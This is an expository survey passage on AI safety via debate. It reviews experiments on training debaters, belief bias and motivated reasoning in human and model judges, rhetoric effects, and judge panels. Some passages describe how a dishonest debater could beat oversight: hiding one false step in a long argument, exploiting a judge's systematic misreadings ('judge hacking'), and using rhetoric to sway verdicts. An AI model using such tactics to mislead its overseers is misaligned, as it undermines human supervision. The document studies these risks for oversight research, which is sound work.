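Barnes thinks the problem might be manageable in two ways. First, honest debaters might usually be able to find a short, stable argument for what they know. She admits that the debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but she doubts that debaters can always find such an argument. For example, an AI system that has learned to translate without seeing any translations may have no such argument for its reading of a sentence. Second, there might be a protocol for determining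 whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any mistake in it. The judge could then accept the proof of the prime-number test but not the liar's list of ranges.

### A first attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the two roles, using multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The prover had to break down the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger AI models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

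The estimator was updated after every round to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts. The prover was updated after every fifth round, using reinforcement learning. The 1-billion-parameter models trained for up to 100 rounds, and the 8-billion-parameter models trained for 120 rounds, which took four days.

The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed small. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%, although it could read the passage.

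Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settled into "degenerate strategies", some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But their results look more like a failure to learn any strategy, and they say that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved much the same. They argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, but they list small models, short debates and limited computing power among its likely causes.

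Their training also departed from the theory. The estimator learned directly from the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, whereas Bob's only incentive in the protocol is to keep Alice's reward down. The experiment shows that such training is hard to get working. But Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation or plant hidden mistakes, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether the protocol would stop obfuscated arguments if training did work.

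### Which questions have stable arguments?

The best candidates are questions that many separate pieces of evidence can answer, with a clear majority supporting the same answer. Whether a drug works may be such a question if there are many good studies. But the evidence has to be independent, unlike the papers that relied on one faulty survey. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether human judges can tell if evidence is independent.

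Mathematical proofs, long calculations and plans in which every step must succeed are usually unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. But this wouldn't help with a long chain of informal reasoning, such as the argument about the iceberg. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That can correct occasional errors of judgement, but it doesn't help find the one false step among 100 if nobody knows which step to ask about.

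Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments. Pfau suggests starting with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. This is a useful test because it isn't obvious what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges study each debate closely, and would test whether they nearly always find the right answer rather than whether they do slightly better than a comparison group.

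To test directly whether debaters can locate mistakes, researchers could also plant one false step in a long argument, tell an expert or an AI model that the conclusion is wrong, and ask which half contains the mistake. Like Leo, a debater who usually picks the right half could probably expose the liar within a few attempts, but one who can only guess would almost never reach the false step.

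## How prior belief and motive distort the judging of arguments

Even if the honest debater points to the faulty step, the judge still has to recognise the fault. This is harder when the judge already believes the argument's conclusion. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students in Plymouth to assume that a short passage was true and judge whether a conclusion followed from it. One passage stated that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The true conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes does not follow, because the premises allow for cigarettes being the only addictive things.

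By swapping the terms, Evans and colleagues produced all four combinations of validity and believability. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the conclusion as following from the passage:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
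| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions as often as valid ones. They also rejected more than half of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, a tendency that would put a debater defending a surprising truth at a disadvantage. The bias remained large in the third experiment, even though the instructions stressed twice that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically.

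In the third experiment, every student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Accepting one hardly predicted accepting the other, so the students did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. Students who accepted such an argument tended to mention its premises in their explanations, while those who rejected it more often brought up irrelevant information.

### Poorer reasoning or a lower threshold?

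In the table, people appear to reason worse about believable conclusions. In the second experiment, validity raised acceptance by 49 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by only 20 when it was believable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may uncritically accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only of those they don't. They also suggested that people misunderstand what "follows" means, and go by belief when the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion.

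But people might reason equally well in both cases and accept weaker-seeming arguments when the conclusion is believable. Suppose each argument gives the judge an impression of strength, and the judge says "valid" if that impression exceeds some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average. A judge who accepts 50% of the invalid arguments will then accept 84% of the valid ones. If the judge lowers the threshold enough to accept 84% of the invalid arguments, they will accept 98% of the valid ones. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 34 points to 14, although the judge is just as good at telling the arguments apart.

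Signal detection theory measures that ability separately from the threshold, as

d′ = z(V) − z(I),

where V and I are the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments and z converts a rate into standard deviations. For the second experiment this gives 1.43 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.67 for believable ones, so a shift in the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference there. However, rates pooled across different people and problems can distort the measure.

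Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, avoided this by modelling individual people and problems in 22 studies with 993 participants, who had also rated their confidence. Participants told valid from invalid arguments almost equally well when the conclusions were believable (0.62) and when they were unbelievable (0.67). On average, belief seems mainly to shift the threshold for calling an argument valid.

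The average may hide differences between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants also took a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers. One question was how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The answer is 100 days. The 111 people who got at least one question right judged arguments better when the conclusions were unbelievable, with a d′ of 1.38 compared with 0.91 for believable ones. The other 71 did poorly with both, at 0.49 and 0.55. Perhaps only people inclined to check their first answer examine an argument more closely when they disbelieve its conclusion.

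Either explanation is a problem for debate, because the two sides defend different conclusions. The side with the more believable conclusion starts with an advantage even if the judge's reasoning is unimpaired.

### Arguments about politics

Few everyday arguments are simply valid or invalid. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) asked people how much they believed political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and how good they found an argument for each claim. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but their own beliefs affected the ratings more. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that in the first of three experiments, the effect of belief was about three times as large as that of argument quality. In the second, whether people stated their beliefs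 before or after rating the arguments made no difference.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-wing and right-wing versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, but reached opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a further experiment with 112 Americans, reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Arguments scored 1.2 points higher when people completely believed the conclusion than when they completely disbelieved it. Belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, much as if people had a lower threshold for accepting any argument whose conclusion they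 believed.

These comparisons between belief and quality depend on the materials. The belief scale runs from one extreme to the other, but the bad arguments were not as bad as an argument can be, so quality might have mattered more with worse ones. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect of belief. The 840 British adults in the study rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

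### Wanting a conclusion to be true

Motivated evaluation means judging arguments more leniently when one wants their conclusion to be true. People have little at stake in a conclusion such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes". In politics, though, they often both believe a conclusion and want it to be true, which makes the effects of prior belief and motive hard to separate.

The classic experiment is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who in 1979 chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty from among Stanford students. Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause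 Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table shows how well participants thought the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought more highly of the study that agreed with them, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. Supporters also said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less so. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives people's views further apart.

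That second conclusion has held up badly. The students reported their own change of opinion, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation. The 1979 participants also all read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show how either study they read affected their opinions.

Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 686 people to read different combinations of studies. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, reading two studies that found deterrence instead of two that didn't made supporters of the death penalty 0.68 points more favourable to it on a seven-point scale, and opponents 0.23 points more favourable. The estimates behind the opponents' figure were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as the evidence. Two larger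 experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, also found no sign that unwelcome information generally backfires. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that it might backfire for some individuals, which an average would hide.

Judges may therefore rate the opposing side's evidence as poor and still move towards that side's view. An experiment that only asks them to rate arguments could make debate look less effective than it is.

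Bias can also affect how hard people look for faults in an argument. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried harder to refute them. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found the same in 2006 with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants also preferred to read arguments from their own side, and polarisation was strongest among those who knew most about politics.

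### Are better reasoners more biased?

If people use their skill mainly to defend their side, a more capable judge may be a more biased one. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with a table of results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version about gun control:

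| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the data support gun control, even though the number 223 stands out and seems to count against it.

When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When it was about gun control, Kahan and colleagues found that people's answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. This could happen if numerate people calculate the percentages only when they dislike their first impression. For example, a supporter of gun control who dislikes what the number 223 suggests would calculate the percentages, while an opponent would accept the first impression without checking.

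Several later experiments did not find this effect of numeracy, though one of them, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, did find motivated reasoning in general. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that this experiment had a different design and that its sample differed in size and in range of ability and ideology. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then used a large, nationally representative American sample and five political issues. People read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not.

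The evidence now favours the view that motive affects how people read data and that skill helps them whatever their motive, but not all of it supports this view. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but could not determine whether numeracy changed the influence of their existing attitudes.

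### When it is reasonable to distrust the evidence

Someone who rates a study as poor because of its result may not be biased. If a kitchen thermometer reads 60 °C in boiling water at sea level, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Bayes' rule supports this inference, because a surprising report is evidence about its source as well as about the world.

Suppose Mia is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, and Nils is 90% sure that it does. Both read a study that finds deterrence. Before seeing the result, each thought there was a 50% chance that the study was sound and would give the right answer. Otherwise, its result would be no better than a coin toss. The study is then three times as likely to find deterrence if deterrence exists (75%) as if it doesn't (25%).

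Mia's odds against deterrence should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which leaves her 75% sure that there is no deterrence. Her estimate of the chance that the study is sound should also fall, from 50% to 17%, while Nils's should rise to 64%. They now disagree sharply about the study's quality, as the participants did in 1979, but neither has made a mistake, and both have moved towards its finding. If a second study of the same kind then finds no deterrence, their confidence that there is none should return to 90% for Mia and 10% for Nils.

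Now suppose Mia first marks the unwelcome study down to 17% because she disagrees with it, and then uses the 17% to decide how much the study should change her mind. She has counted her original opinion twice. The table shows the results if both of them treat every study this way:

| Probability that there is no deterrence | Mia | Nils |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% |
| One study finding deterrence, by Bayes' rule | 75% | 4% |
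| The same study, counting the opinion twice | 87% | 2% |
| One study on each side, by Bayes' rule | 90% | 10% |
| The same two studies, counting the opinion twice | 97% | 3% |

Quality ratings alone can't distinguish the two ways of reasoning, so the 1979 ratings are weak evidence of bias. Changes in belief are more informative. In this example, mixed evidence moves Mia's and Nils's beliefs further apart only if they count their opinions twice, and careful before-and-after measurements have mostly not found this happening in people. But polarisation doesn't prove bias either. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025) argue in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* that Bayesian reasoners can polarise if they disagree about whether their sources are independent, for example whether five newspapers checked a story separately or all copied it from one agency.

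To detect the effect of motive, researchers have to vary what people want while holding their prior beliefs constant. Stagnaro and colleagues controlled statistically for prior beliefs and found that people were still more accurate when the results were welcome. The competitive debaters described earlier provide cleaner evidence, because a random draw decided which side they had a reason to favour. Their beliefs shifted towards that side.

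The Bayesian defence also applies only to some questions. A judge who wants to know whether a claim is true should use everything they know, but the students in Plymouth had to decide whether a claim followed from a passage, so their knowledge of cigarettes was irrelevant. Bayes' rule takes the starting belief as given, so if Mia's 90% comes from a rumour, she can follow the rule perfectly and still give good studies too little weight.

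An unbiased judge can therefore still be hard to correct. Even if deterrence is real, Mia needs three independent studies of this kind before she thinks it more likely than not. A short debate may not give her that much evidence, which is one reason to test debate separately on judges who start out wrong, as later experiments do.

### Biased speakers and better listeners

The researchers Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think these biases make more sense if people reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to accept others' arguments. According to their argumentative theory, looking for arguments on only one side helps a speaker persuade, while listeners benefit from being more demanding because accepting a bad argument could harm them.

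Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, concludes that reasoning should work better when people with conflicting opinions debate more, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments than producing them. A person thinking alone mostly collects support for a first impression, while in a discussion other people raise objections.

The theory requires only that listeners evaluate others' arguments better than their own, not that they be impartial. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, tested this by showing people an argument they had written a few minutes earlier as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer.

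The theory's best-known evidence about groups uses a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other"? Many people pick A and 3. The right answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas no letter behind the 3 could.

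In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9% chance of solving it alone, only about 40% of groups would include someone who could. Some groups must therefore have worked out the answer by talking, rather than adopting it from a member who already knew it.

This result is impressive, but it comes from only 20 groups, and the puzzle suits discussion unusually well. Anyone can check the answer once someone explains it, and nobody gains from defending a wrong one. Neither is true of a question such as whether the death penalty deters murder. When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate about contested facts, accuracy barely changed and confidence rose. Advocates before a judge, unlike the groups given Wason's puzzle, also don't stop arguing when they see that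 they are wrong. In that setting, the theory predicts a benefit only if the judge evaluates both cases well, and the experiments on everyday arguments give some reason to doubt that judges do.

### Belief bias in language models

Replacing human judges with AI models does not automatically remove the problem. Models learn from text in which believable statements are common, and they made human-like errors in early tests. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews this work, including a 2024 study in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models' judgements depended on content in both syllogisms and Wason's card puzzle. Other researchers found the same with other rules of logic.

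More recent results vary greatly between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms and three variants of each, including one with made-up words such as "blargs". It measured bias by how much more accurate a model was when logic agreed with common sense than when the two conflicted. This gap was less than 2 percentage points for the best models but reached 46.9 for weaker ones. By the same measure, the students in Plymouth had a gap of 39 to 65 points.

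The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in this test and probably handle short syllogisms well. Results for weaker models still matter because debate experiments often use a weak model as the judge to imitate a person supervising a more capable system. A small gap on syllogisms also doesn't show that a model will judge a long political or scientific argument without favouring the answer it already rates as plausible.

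A 2026 competition, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, treats this bias as a fault in its own right. Systems judged 960 syllogisms, half with believable conclusions and half without, and received the score

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE measures how far content affected their answers. If both quantities are in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when CE is 0 but only 34 when CE is 5.

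One reason for such a penalty is that a model can contain a working procedure for logic and still give biased answers. The FregeLogic paper cites a 2025 study that traced how a model solves syllogisms and found interference with this procedure from other parts of the network that encode beliefs about the world. FregeLogic therefore combines language models with formal verification. A formal checker gives the same verdict whatever the sentences are about, but a person or a model must first translate the argument into symbols, and belief can influence the translation.

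## Whether AI debate corrects judges who start out wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with strong and opposite opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed about 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream scientific views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical ones.

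The AI model GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim in 448 debates and one randomly chosen side in 448 consultancies. It could cite relevant sources, and judges could ask questions. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each kind of session:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
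| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The 15.2% improvement reported in the paper's abstract for mainstream judges is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance.

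Before the debate, the sceptics were right about 62% of the specific claims, almost as often as the mainstream judges, so they were not, on the whole, the judges who started out wrong. A better test is what happened to people who first gave a wrong answer. The published figures for mainstream judges imply that debate corrected about 43% of their wrong answers and overturned 13% of their right ones. A consultant that contradicted them corrected 78% of their wrong answers when it argued for the truth, but overturned about 60% of their right ones when it argued for a falsehood. An honest consultant therefore corrects more errors than a debate does. Debate is still useful to a judge who can't tell whether to trust a consultant, because it overturns far fewer right answers than a consultant arguing for a falsehood.

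Judges who were sure of a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. Debate changed the minds of 62% of wrong judges whose confidence was below 40 out of 100, but only 33% of those whose confidence was above 70. Debate also left people overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time.

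Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge in their place. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges with personas could supervise advanced AI systems. But the personas did not make GPT-4o judge like the people. It agreed with them in 66% of debates, slightly less often than without a persona. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that debate can correct a biased judge.

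### Unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Their 507 participants each took part in only one session, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The judges assigned to debate happened to start below the 48% average for all human judges, and a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Comparing accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy avoids this problem. Accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate, close to the 10-point difference in the COVID-19 study.

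To see whether people had learned something general, Carro and colleagues asked some of them a related question instead of the one they had read about. After the debate on US policy towards supersonic flight, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Because this is close to the 57.6% for the original questions, Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit carried over. But the uncertainty around the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may have carried over fully or hardly at all.

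People's verdicts were more accurate when they were more confident after the debate. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but excluded almost three quarters of the verdicts.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tracked the eye movements of people reading AI-generated debates on controversial issues. Compared with a system that retrieved material for two opposing stances, the debates did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or shift people away from their prior beliefs, but they did weaken the effect of individual tendencies towards bias.

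AI judges, all of them models that score lower than the debaters on standard tests, gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiment:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could not raise their accuracy much. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6% and Claude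 Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. A model may have kept its false belief because it was told to hold it, rather than because the true side's arguments were unconvincing.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

A supervisor will often see an AI system's answer before checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

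The extra guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Both groups would have done slightly better by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Online research made people more confident in that answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but part of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise their estimate to 79%. If the answer is in fact wrong, their estimate has moved in the wrong direction because the research rarely turns up the decisive fact, not because they reasoned badly.

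Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were right more often in shorter conversations with the model. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person who knows 30% of the answers and accepts those of a model that is 75% accurate on the rest will score 82.5% without catching any of the model's errors. This strategy gives no protection against those errors once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

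These results suggest comparing debate with an adviser that chooses its own answer and is usually right, which is a harder test than a consultant that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method were more accurate than a leading AI model in that adviser role. In their pilot with 192 people, those who read one AI-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. The pilot did not test longer debates, in which each side can answer the other.

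Deferring to an adviser makes people less accurate when the adviser is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, participants with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident. They also almost never said that they didn't know.

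A single AI persuader is not reliably more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models instructed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory could substantially raise or lower belief in it among Americans who were unsure about it. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. In a debate, the opponent can supply the correction immediately, which may be why debate misled far fewer judges than consultancy did in the COVID-19 study.

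### When one side has the better rhetoric

An opponent's correction helps only if the judge gives it enough weight. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could interfere with how judges weigh arguments. AI debaters argued about detective stories, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both could use all the facts in the story and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four kinds of rhetorical change and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 participants judged one dialogue and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

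On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually. One kind also gave the altered side an extra supporting reason, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of presentation.

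Liu and colleagues also screened the altered dialogues on six AI models, keeping only those that moved at least one model towards the altered side and moved none away from it. The 8.6-point effect is therefore probably larger than an ordinary rhetorical flourish would produce. It may be more relevant to a debater that has learned through training which arguments win, since that debater would also keep what works.

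The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it. But the researchers asked about the rhetoric only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when that side spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, they used only four mysteries, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Judges could have done better on the first two because those mysteries were easier.

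This experiment is compatible with the gains that Rahman, Carro and their colleagues found. Suppose the honest debater wins 60% of debates when both sides argue plainly, and rhetoric adds 8.6 percentage points to the win rate of whoever uses it. The honest debater then wins 68.6% of debates when only it uses rhetoric and 51.4% when only the liar does. If these two cases are equally common, the average is still 60%. Most experiments give both sides the same model and similar instructions, so average accuracy can be high even when many individual verdicts depend on presentation. If winning is rewarded, honest debaters also have a reason to put effort into rhetoric.

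### Panels of judges

One judge's weaknesses might matter less on a panel. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made a theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, dishonest debaters could win this way, and diverse juries may reduce the risk.

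A jury could make it harder for Kim to lie about the charity's 1,024 donations. Suppose a judge misreads 1% of the records in a way that Kim could use. She then has about ten places to hide the lie, and she needs only one. If three judges make their mistakes independently and decide by majority, only about one panel in four will have any record that at least two members misread. With seven judges, only about one panel in 3,000 will have a record that a majority misreads. A jury helps less if its members tend to misread the same records.

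*SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges of whether answers are correct, gives a formula for this dependence. If each of K judges errs with probability ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no number of them can reduce it more than two independent judges would. In practice, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

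Human panels did somewhat better in Carro and colleagues' experiment. When the panel members' separate verdicts were combined, with confident votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the gain came from the debate and about 4 points came from voting. By simple majority, panels of three were right 62.5% of the time, while three such judges with unrelated errors would reach about 67%. The panels may have fallen short because their members all read the same debate, so a misleading one could mislead several of them at once.

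Panels of AI judges showed no significant overall gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even without that requirement, lone dissenters on three-judge panels sometimes gave in to the majority. Those with the right answer did so 26% of the time, compared with 18% for those with the wrong answer, although the first group had been more confident. This may be partly because the models held more firmly to the false beliefs the researchers had given them.

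In panels of seven drawn from five different models, by contrast, correct minorities gave way to the majority 11% of the time and wrong ones 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may come from the mix of models or the mix of personas. But the panels had been right 61% of the time before they read the debate, so part of the gain only recovered accuracy they had lost after reading it. The debaters in these experiments argued for statements the researchers had assigned, so they couldn't do as Kim does and look for a claim on which most of the panel would be wrong.

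## When debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters

A judge with no mistaken beliefs can still reach the wrong verdict, because the debaters may know things the judge doesn't. In an information gap, the debaters have evidence the judge can't see, such as the text of a story. In a capability gap, everyone has the same evidence, but the debaters are better at working out what follows from it. Debate has most clearly helped judges when the gap is in information. Results for capability gaps have been mixed, and experiments from 2026 begin to explain why.

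Suppose Omar and Petra have read a long story about a spaceship, and the judge hasn't. They disagree about why the captain turned back. Petra says the ship was short of fuel and quotes the captain: "We haven't the fuel to go on." Omar says the captain was afraid and quotes the next line: "It was a lie, and the crew knew it." If software confirms that both sentences are in the story, the judge knows that neither debater invented them. The judge can also see, without reading the rest of the story, how the second sentence changes the meaning of the first. If Petra had no opponent, she could have left out the second sentence.

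Now suppose they argue about a short computer program for finding the largest number in a list. The program starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it reaches. The judge can see the whole program, so quoting it adds nothing. But Omar can tell the judge to try the list −3, −5. The program returns 0, although the largest number is −3. The judge might never have thought of negative numbers, but can check this counterexample as easily as a quotation. If the program were correct, Petra would need a longer argument, because she would have to show that it works for every list.

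### Experiments with hidden texts

The early experiments used hard questions about long passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer them. Results improved when the judges could not see the text. In a study by Michael and colleagues, people argued about stories hidden from the human judges, who did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in those consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can present that evidence.

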